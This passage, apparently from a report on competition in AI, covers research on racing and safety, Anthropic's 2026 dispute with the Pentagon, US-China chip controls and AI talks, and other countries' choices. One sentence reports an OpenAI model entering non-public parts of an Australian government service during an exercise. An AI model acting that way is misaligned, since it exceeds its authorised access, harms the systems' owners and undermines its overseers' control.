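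Hardly any law dealt specifically with AI when they wrote, so their doubts about regulation are less convincing today. They also worried that companies would move to countries with looser rules, and that sudden progress could give one company a huge advantage before customers or courts could react. Companies can also influence the law. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, says in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that they have stalled meaningful regulation for years and so brought the race on themselves.

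Many people who work at AI companies care about more than money. Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as if they wanted only profit, but they call this assumption a worst case and don't find it plausible. They warn that treating companies this way can make the assumption come true.

### Evidence from structural biology

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) compares scientific work done under strong and weak competition. It studies structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a shape gets more of the credit. Teams deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each structure on measures such as how well it fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein could use these scores to measure the quality of the work without asking anyone's opinion.

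They estimated how promising each protein was from what scientists knew before starting work on it, such as how many papers already discussed it. Then they compared proteins near the top of this ranking (the 90th percentile) with those near the bottom (the 10th) among 16,215 structures from university and company laboratories. Teams raced each other on about 10% of the promising proteins, compared with 6% of the less promising ones. Scientists finished the promising ones two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took almost two years, and the quality of their structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

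Important proteins might be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein looked at 4,219 structures from publicly funded groups whose mission was to map as wide a range of proteins as possible. These groups published only about a fifth of their structures in journals, so they had little reason to race. Their work on unimportant proteins was about as good as everyone else's, but their work on important ones was clearly better. If difficulty affects both kinds of laboratory equally, competition lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations and shortened the work by more than four months.

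Another of their tests is less convincing. Structures that were in a race were only 0.018 standard deviations worse than the rest, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Hill and Stein explain that scientists respond to the risk of a rival, and that actual races are a noisy measure of that risk. They therefore used whether a protein was human to predict competition, since human proteins attract more medical interest. The estimated effect on quality became nearly 400 times as large, but the estimated effect on speed became only 12 times as large. If noise alone explained the change, both effects should have grown by about the same factor. Human proteins may therefore differ in quality for some other reason.

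Hill and Stein also ran an experiment, which avoids this problem. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. They told about half of them, chosen at random, that a rival team was very likely, and told the rest that one was unlikely. Those who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. Their score on a list of six precautions, such as repeating key experiments, was 3.4% lower. A survey of 8,237 researchers in several sciences gave broadly similar results. People may behave differently in real projects, but these answers suggest that scientists who expect a rival shorten their projects far more than they cut back on checks, although they may also do each check less thoroughly.

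Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that scientific teams beaten to a result received less attention but were only 2.6% less likely to publish. Competition can apparently lower quality even when the team that finishes second still gets much of the reward.

Hill and Stein say the same thing can happen elsewhere only if people agree on which projects are promising, losing hurts, and less time means worse work. AI developers largely agree on what to build. Less time probably means less testing, though a developer can also speed up by buying chips. The comparison is weaker on quality, because scientists can look up a protein structure's scores, while AI models have no agreed safety score. A company in a hurry could therefore neglect safety more easily.

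The mistakes also differ in how they can be repaired. Later teams solved many of the important proteins again and recovered about three quarters of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this repair work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, and the first improvement took three years on average. A developer can fix a model on its own servers much faster, but it cannot undo a catastrophe or recall weights it has published. The study makes it plausible that a race would lead conscientious engineers to cut corners, but we cannot use its numbers to estimate how much danger that adds.

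### The race to the top

Competition might also make companies more careful. In what Anthropic calls a "race to the top", one company adopts a higher standard and shows that it is affordable, and its rivals copy it so that they don't look careless to customers, staff and governments. Once several companies have adopted it, lawmakers can more easily require it of the rest. The best example is the spread of company safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one.

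Askell and colleagues list five things that make a company more willing to take care:

- more confidence that its rivals will do the same
- larger gains if everyone is careful
- smaller losses if it is careful alone
- smaller gains from exploiting its rivals' care
- larger losses if nobody is careful

A company that publicly takes precautions first gives its rivals more confidence to do the same. Rivals can also lose less by being careful, because they can copy its methods instead of inventing their own. Since the companies compete year after year, each can also reward others for being careful and respond when a rival stops.

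The safety frameworks are weaker evidence than they first appear that competition can improve safety. Rivals copied the format of Anthropic's framework but set their own danger thresholds, and Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause development. Governments also encouraged companies to adopt frameworks at the Seoul summit, so competition was not the only reason they spread.

Older industries give some idea of when voluntary standards last. American nuclear operators have a joint institute that inspects their plants and spreads good practice, and chemical companies have a programme called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues report that the nuclear institute has the better reputation, possibly because it works with a government regulator that can punish offenders. A race to the top is therefore most likely to spread precautions that are cheap and visible, while expensive ones probably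 need a regulator to enforce them.

### The careful leader

Some people who accept that racing is dangerous still think a careful developer should stay at the frontier. New dangers tend to appear first in the most capable models, so safety researchers need to work with those models. Training them costs so much that a company needs competitive products to pay for it. Governments also listen to the companies whose systems they use. If the careful company stopped, less careful rivals would gain its customers and much of its staff.

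Anthropic's work for the American armed forces shows how this influence might arise. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. A company with weaker models would have had little chance to set conditions for their use.

Whether the careful company does more good than harm depends on how much it speeds up the others. Suppose two developers are racing, and whichever wins has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A third, more careful developer joins them, with a 5% chance of causing one if it wins. If all three are equally likely to win, the total risk falls from 10% to 8.3%. But if the extra competition makes all three hurry and raises each one's risk by a fifth, the total risk returns to 10%. In most of the formal models described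 earlier, adding a competitor increases the danger.

Every developer can also believe that it is the careful one. As its rivals get stronger, keeping up with them will seem even more important, so it may never find a good time to stop. OpenAI tried to deal with this problem in 2018 by promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. A company that relies on the careful-leader argument could likewise say in advance what would make it give up its place in the race.

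Some of the benefits don't require a company to build frontier models. METR and the government institutes study models built by others, although they depend on the developers for access.

### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that AI companies accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. Amodei wrote that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. He also argued that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance, since the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. By his account, the Pentagon threatened to use emergency powers to make Anthropic remove the safeguards, and to label it a "supply chain risk", a term never before applied to an American company.

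The next day President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went ahead with the designation, and within hours OpenAI announced its own deal. By May eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and SpaceX, had agreed to put their AI on classified military networks "for lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop (2026). Anthropic's refusal did not keep frontier AI from the Pentagon.

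Competition may have changed the terms on which AI companies supply the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two prohibitions as Anthropic and adds a third, against high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud, controls their safeguards and keeps its own staff involved. But the contract still permits "all lawful purposes", and its ban on the AI directing autonomous weapons applies only where law or policy requires human control.

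On 2 March OpenAI announced new wording that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Amodei had raised this problem four days earlier, and his refusal had drawn public attention to it, so he probably deserves some of the credit for the change.

Critics doubted that these protections would work. Soon after the deal, Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that OpenAI's claim to have prevented mass surveillance appeared misleading at best. The Intercept (2026) complained that the company offered no proof. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms, but Google's later agreement seems looser. The Decoder cites a report that Google promised to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. If that is right, OpenAI's stricter terms did not become the standard.

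Fortune (2026) reported that nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI had urged their companies to refuse the same two uses. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its deal. Staff pressure may have encouraged OpenAI to improve its contract, but it did not stop either company from signing.

It is unclear how much the refusal cost Anthropic. The company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But in March, Amodei had told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the vast majority of them were unaffected. Anthropic had reason to play down the damage when reassuring customers and to emphasise it when suing the government. The refusal also attracted consumers, and Axios reported that the company rose to the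 top of Apple's App Store charts in the following days.

The courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, reported in August that a federal judge in San Francisco had found that the government illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, which meant that the Pentagon saw Anthropic's safeguards as a defect in the product. The company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

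This went beyond ordinary competition, because the government punished Anthropic as well as hiring its rivals, whereas a private customer could only have taken its business elsewhere. Still, the dispute weakens the careful-leader argument. Anthropic's models were already widely used across the Pentagon, and Amodei wrote that, to his knowledge, the two exceptions had never held back their adoption. That influence wasn't enough to keep the exceptions once the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, try to force a company to remove them, or make do with weaker models.

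## How the rivalry shapes diplomacy between the United States and China

The Pentagon wants AI that its suppliers cannot restrict, and Chinese planners have to assume the Pentagon will get it. American planners assume much the same about China's armed forces. This suspicion makes agreements harder to reach, but the rivalry also gives both governments things to bargain with and a common reason to prevent accidents.

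### The security dilemma

In a *security dilemma*, steps that one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, so it takes similar steps. Both can end up worse off even though neither wanted a conflict. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A tank division, for example, can defend a border or cross it, whereas a fortress can only defend.

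Like a tank division, AI can be used for defense or attack. A model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair them or help an intelligence service break in, and outsiders can't tell which by looking at the chips that run it. A rival also has to plan for how those chips could be used in a crisis. If a country's armed forces use 2% of its AI chips but could take over the rest, a cautious rival will prepare for fifty times the military computing power now in use.

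This overlap also makes arms control difficult. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare AI with nuclear technology, which needs visible facilities and has a narrow range of uses. Because AI is used throughout the economy, inspectors looking for military systems would have to see military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts, but armies have a less obvious reason to make their systems easy to recognise.

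Two other contributors, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, disagree about whether speed makes the dilemma worse. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage replies that speed itself leads companies and states to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument supports openness more than speed, since the leading developers have responded to competition by publishing less.

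The security dilemma explains only part of the rivalry, because it assumes that both sides mainly want to be safe, while the US government also openly seeks dominance. If Chinese leaders find that threatening, they have understood it correctly, and better communication won't remove the threat.

### Why agreement is difficult

A government that thinks second place would be a disaster will refuse any limit that might make it lose the lead. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he told a Breitbart event that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Bessent also leads the AI talks with China, so the official with the most say over cooperation places about the highest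 possible value on winning the race.

Distrust also makes diplomacy harder. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists three American actions around the first summit of the year. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, and the Treasury sanctioned Chinese refineries that bought Iranian oil. Two days before President Trump landed, prosecutors unsealed charges accusing a California mayor of acting as an illegal Chinese agent.

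The two governments also disagree about whether talks should lead to global rules. In October, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts...*, 2026). A month earlier, his ministry had said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). On the American side, Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Each position suits the government that holds it, because shared rules would most constrain the country in the lead, which has little reason to accept them if it expects to stay ahead.

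### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

American export controls are the main way in which Washington tries to keep its lead. The first set, in October 2022, measured a chip's processing performance by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works with. Nvidia's A100 chip scored

$$312\times 16=4{,}992,$$

just over the limit of 4,800. But the rule applied only to chips that also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold China nearly the same chip as the A800, followed by the H800, a similar version of its much faster H100. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800s that it could buy legally. Washington dropped the connection test a year after introducing it.

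| Date | American decision | What Chinese developers could still do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts fast, well-connected chips and advanced chipmaking equipment | Buy the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Drops the connection test | Buy the H20, a much slower chip with fast memory |
| December 2024 | Restricts the fast memory that AI chips need | Use stockpiles and rent chips abroad |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Rent chips abroad and buy Huawei's |
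| July 2025 | Says it will license the H20 again | Buy the H20, though Beijing discouraged it |
| December 2025 | Agrees to license the H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue | Order the H200, if Beijing agrees |
| November 2026 | Restricts chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Buy licensed H200s and Chinese chips |

The controls have therefore loosened as well as tightened. The H200 does almost seven times as much computation as the H20, which Washington had briefly blocked. The November rule tightened the controls. Until then, a Chinese developer could rent the best Nvidia chips in a data centre abroad without importing anything. Data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies now need licences for advanced AI chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Commerce Department announced the rule on 16 November, and it took effect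 on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen.

### How far the controls slow Chinese developers

Supporters argue that a shortage of chips keeps China behind and gives the United States more time. We can estimate how much time. Suppose the leader has $k$ times as much compute as a follower, and better methods divide the compute needed for a given ability by $g$ every year. If the follower learns each method as soon as the leader does, it can match the leader's model after

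$$\frac{\ln k}{\ln g}\ \text{years}.$$

If $g$ is 3, a tenfold shortage delays the follower by about 25 months. But in August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only 4.4 months behind on Epoch AI's index, the delay that a 1.5-fold shortage would cause. American developers' advantage in chips is surely larger than that, so Chinese developers must have made up the difference in other ways, such as inventing more efficient methods, distilling American models, renting chips abroad or smuggling them.

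Smuggling is substantial but hard to measure. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate in December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips, PBS News reported.

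Chinese developers say the chip shortage hurts them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Companies have an interest in exaggerating the harm from rules they want lifted, but Moonshot's expectation fits Ahmed's warning that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

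The controls have probably delayed Chinese developers by months rather than years, and large gaps in the rules have limited their effect. The November rule is the first serious attempt to close the rental gap, and test scores can't yet show whether it works. A longer American lead makes AI safer only if American developers use the extra time for safety rather than to go faster.

Critics usually argue that US chip export controls speed up Chinese self-reliance. Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the controls began in 2022 and had included it in the "Made in China 2025" plan, but Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's products. The controls gave those companies a commercial reason to do what their government wanted, and Chinese chipmakers took much of Nvidia's market in China.

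Lifting the controls has not reversed this. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November that there was "a paucity of orders" for the H200 while China built its own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind". In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum published by Stanford University, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says that China's leading AI companies want the chips, but security officials will accept them only as a temporary bridge. Those officials have a good argument, because Washington could restore the ban at any time. Loosening the controls now may therefore slow Huawei less than never imposing them would have.

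### Chips and rare earths as bargaining tools

China has its own means of pressure because it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for electric motors, disk drives and missiles. In late September 2025 the United States extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. Ten days later China announced much wider controls on rare earths, including case-by-case reviews of exports for advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses. Trump then threatened an extra 100% tariff. When he and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October, both sides suspended their new controls for a year.

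Each government had threatened to withhold something the other could not quickly replace, and both backed down. But this kind of pressure weakens over time, because the targeted country starts looking for other suppliers. Paul Triolo, also writing for DigiChina, thinks both countries have overused such pressure and that every new control invites retaliation. He disagrees with people in Washington who expect to end the dependence on Chinese rare earths quickly.

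Chips are hard to bargain with. If selling China an H200 endangers American security, it is hard to justify the sale in exchange for soybean purchases, and if the danger is small, the controls give up sales for little benefit. Washington has been willing to negotiate over some chips but not others. The H200 has also been a weak concession because Beijing has hesitated to accept it.

Rare earths gave China more leverage in 2026, though it committed to little. After the May summit, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) reported that China would "address U.S. concerns" about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. The Korean outlet fnnews (2026) noted that this was not a specific agreement. According to *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, Beijing wanted to extend the trade truce and head off new export controls. Beijing got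 more time but did not prevent the November rule, and the two governments had still not resolved their dispute over rare earths.

### A shared interest in avoiding accidents

Rivals can gain from preventing accidents even if they agree on nothing else. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June 2026, during an internal company exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, Beijing might have mistaken the accident for an American attack, and a prompt explanation would have helped both countries.

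A channel for that explanation is useful only if the other side answers and believes what it hears. A state that launched a deliberate cyberattack could also call it an accident. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two ministries already had a telephone line.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview seems to have made Chinese officials take the danger more seriously. Lee writes that they first dismissed the model's hacking ability as American hype or an excuse to restrict Chinese access, but later worried that American companies could keep such models to themselves while Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure remained exposed. In this case, the American lead gave China a reason both to talk and to build its own version, and Lee expects China to do both.

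*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former officials who argued in July that discussions of AI safety would give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. This is a sensible reason for the United States, which is ahead, to take part, but it may also make Chinese officials say less.

### The talks of 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Biden left office.

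In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their summaries of the meeting. The statement was a political declaration with no inspections, and there was little sign that either country planned to let AI launch its missiles. The two countries gave up almost nothing by making it, but later negotiators could cite it as wording that both presidents had accepted.

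### Beijing in May and Washington in September

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to hold an AI dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The American fact sheet covers aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths but does not mention AI. Beijing was apparently keener than Washington to announce the dialogue.

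The first session took place in September, before the second summit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the session was part of the eighth round of trade talks. This may help explain why Bessent, a finance minister, leads the American side. It also links the AI talks to tariffs and farm purchases, which gives both governments more to bargain with but means that a trade dispute could stop the AI talks.

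Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. This time the two official accounts largely matched. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported an agreement to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, meet again in November and create a channel for AI-related incidents. The White House announced the same three measures, but said both sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term. China's announcement still called it artificial intelligence.

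Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it. According to Stan, the United States had earlier proposed an alert system for incidents that threatened national security. That would be a narrower test than "AI-related", and it is unclear from the published terms which test applies.

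The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, and the summit produced no major breakthroughs, CBS News reported. Analysts still thought the new working groups might stop disputes from escalating. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

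### Shenzhen in November

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, and to set up the direct channel agreed in September. He warned against "illusions" about the countries' differences. EconoTimes noted a week later that China's public summary contained no agenda this detailed, and that the governments had not announced a date for the November session. Neither government appears to have announced a date since, so the September session is the only one publicly known to have taken place.

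Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he said he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it, which is compatible with supporting guardrails if they are weak enough.

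Bessent's account of the military understanding is more specific but contains two different promises. He told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". A drone that picked and attacked a single truck without human involvement would break the first promise but probably not the second. When Bessent repeated the point, he spoke only of major operations.

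The account also comes only from the American side, whereas both governments published the Lima statement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds in its headline that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. A human who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets chosen by AI is "involved", but may have little control.

### What each step requires

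No step in this record is a treaty, and none sets a penalty for breaking it.

| Step | What the governments undertook | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing beyond the meeting itself | Whether to meet again |
| Lima, November 2024 | To keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | How AI may be used in warning systems and planning |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold a dialogue, by China's account | The date and agenda |
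| Washington, September 2026 | To meet again in November and set up an incident channel | What counts as an incident, who answers and whether reporting is compulsory |
| Shenzhen, November 2026: guardrails | Nothing specific | What "minimum" means |
| Shenzhen, November 2026: military use | To involve humans in major military action, by Bessent's account | What counts as "major" and "involved", and how anyone would check |

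The incident channel could still be useful without a treaty, because both sides benefit when a warning prevents a war. But it needs staff and agreed procedures. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the countries lack a shared understanding of when to warn each other and how to respond. Without one, one government may think an incident too small to report while the other treats it as an attack. Kyle Chan suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive.

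### Racing and talking at the same time

People on both sides of the debate sometimes treat racing and talking as alternatives. Some supporters of a race see talks as a trap that would slow America down, and some opponents fear that export controls make cooperation impossible. The events of 2026 fit neither view:

- In April, Kratsios accused China of stealing American AI. In May, the two presidents agreed to hold a dialogue on it.
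- In September, Bessent said that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Less than three weeks later, the two governments agreed on an incident channel.
- On 16 November, Washington cut Chinese access to foreign data centres. Three days later, Xi received Trump in Shenzhen.

The controls may still have harmed the talks in ways outsiders cannot see. The Chinese delegation used part of the Geneva meeting to complain about American restrictions. Without the new rule, Beijing might have offered more in Shenzhen, or it might have offered less because it felt no pressure. One case is not enough to tell which, but the controls did not stop the two governments from meeting.

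The talks have also not slowed either side down. None of the steps limits how many chips a country may use, how large a model it may train or when a company may release it. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories must keep their lead. So far the governments have agreed only on measures that do not weaken either side's position in the race. If the race is a stag hunt, regular contact could still build some of the trust needed for an agreement that requires greater concessions.

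The Cold War is a reasonable guide to how long it could take to move from a hotline to limits on AI. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not sign their first limits on long-range missiles until 1972. In those nine years, the Soviet Union added thousands of nuclear warheads. If AI develops as quickly as Amodei or Aschenbrenner expects, the United States and China will have much less time. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and tariff cuts and the trade truce are likely to be on the agenda, according to AsiaOne.

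## What the rivalry does to other countries and international bodies

Other governments have no part in the talks between Trump and Xi, but most of them will depend on American or Chinese AI. A country that cannot lead in AI can commit to one power's chips and models, buy from both, build its own capacity, or join other countries in making rules. Many governments combine these options, because no single one gives them both the best technology and control over it.

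### Four options

Aligning with the United States is the quickest way to get large numbers of the best chips. In November 2026 Washington agreed to let Qatar import up to 300,000 of them through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Qatar gains a large computing industry, with up to 100,000 chips for its national AI company, QAI, but up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies run there. Qatar must also meet American conditions on physical access, remote access and checks on customers.

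Buying from both powers gives a country an alternative if one supplier raises its prices or withdraws. Kazakhstan has kept this option open. In June, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed it as a member of Pax Silica, an American-led group that cooperates on AI supply chains. Three weeks later it became a founding member of China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that Kazakhstan's president praised China's leadership at the launch. So far neither power has made Kazakhstan choose between them, but Washington could do so by making that choice a condition of chip licences.

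France has gone furthest in Europe towards building its own capacity, through the developer Mistral. In April 2026 Mistral was about 16 months behind the best model by Epoch AI's scores. Such a company can still be worth supporting as insurance, because a government that loses access to the best model will want a weaker one it can keep. India is building on a smaller scale, and subsidises chips for startups that train models in Indian languages. It is also aligning with the United States, and joined Pax Silica in February.

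The last option is to make rules together. A country without a frontier developer has little say over how OpenAI or DeepSeek tests a model, but a large group of countries could set common conditions for selling in their markets. Indonesia, with more than 280 million people, is a founding member of WAICO. The founding agreement commits the organisation to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to People's Daily Online's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Membership gives Indonesia a voice, but WAICO does not yet have any rule that a developer would have to follow.

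### The cut-off of June 2026

On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the problem narrow and said other public models could find the same software flaws. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The European Union also had to negotiate with the White House over access to the models.

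Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington lifted the order at the end of the month but said it could reimpose it. According to MLex (2026), Washington at first cleared Mythos 5, the stronger model for hacking, only for American organisations.

The episode strengthened calls for *AI sovereignty*, meaning a country's ability to keep using AI, and to decide how to use it, without another government's permission. *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) reports such calls across the political spectrum, including from Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands.

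A country can have partial sovereignty over the AI it uses. If a model's weights sit on a domestic server, the model keeps running even if a foreign government orders its developer to cut users off, and chips already in the country keep working if deliveries stop. A country with both would keep its current abilities but fall further behind as newer models came out. Awkwardly for American allies, the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the cheapest protection against another order like June's is a model from DeepSeek or Moonshot.

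The EU continued to cooperate with Washington, signing the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June while it was still cut off. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) said that such cooperation would contribute to "tech sovereignty". That is defensible, because no European country can make advanced chips without foreign suppliers. But by June Europeans were worried about their dependence on the United States, even though Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, had promised in New Delhi in February to say "no to weaponised dependency", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*.

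### What Washington offers

The main American offer is an export programme that President Trump ordered in July 2025. Groups of companies put together complete packages of hardware, data, models, security and applications, and American diplomats present these to foreign buyers as a "menu". Chosen packages get faster export reviews and help with federal financing, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026).

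Washington has a reason to want countries to buy complete packages rather than chips alone. A data centre full of Nvidia chips can run Alibaba's Qwen just as well as an American model, so a country that bought only the chips could still build its public services on Chinese AI. The United States would earn the revenue without gaining the influence over standards that the 2025 action plan describes as winning.

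The programme started slowly, with delays and confusion in March, according to Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026). *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported 78 applications by July, three times as many as officials had expected, and quoted a Commerce Department official calling the export drive "a race America has to win". The department named the first 33 groups in mid-November. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for single deals without the full package. This makes the programme easier to use but gives up some of its purpose.

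Being on the list does not guarantee a sale. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the government may only approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If so, the programme helps the exporters without winning over any undecided country.

Pax Silica grew from seven signatories in December 2025 to 25 by August 2026 (ITIF, *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, 2026). Its members include the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced lithography machines, and South Korea, which makes much of the world's fast memory. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, defends the group but lists the usual criticisms that it is non-binding and unfocused and leaves out Canada and Mexico. In November ten countries, including India, Qatar, Singapore and Britain, also signed a San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology (Combs,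 *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026).

Joining Pax Silica does not guarantee a country access to American chips. The American rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. The rule treats Singapore, one of the first members of Pax Silica, the same as Indonesia and Brazil, which joined China's organisation in July, so it does not seem to be a punishment for joining that organisation. American companies operating in the five countries are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, which gives them an advantage over local data-centre firms.

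### What China offers

China cannot match the offer to Qatar because it is short of advanced chips itself. Its strongest product abroad is the open-weight model, which a ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta can adapt to local languages. Beijing cannot withdraw a model once others have copied it. But a government that uses one has to find any hidden flaws itself, and few have the staff to do so.

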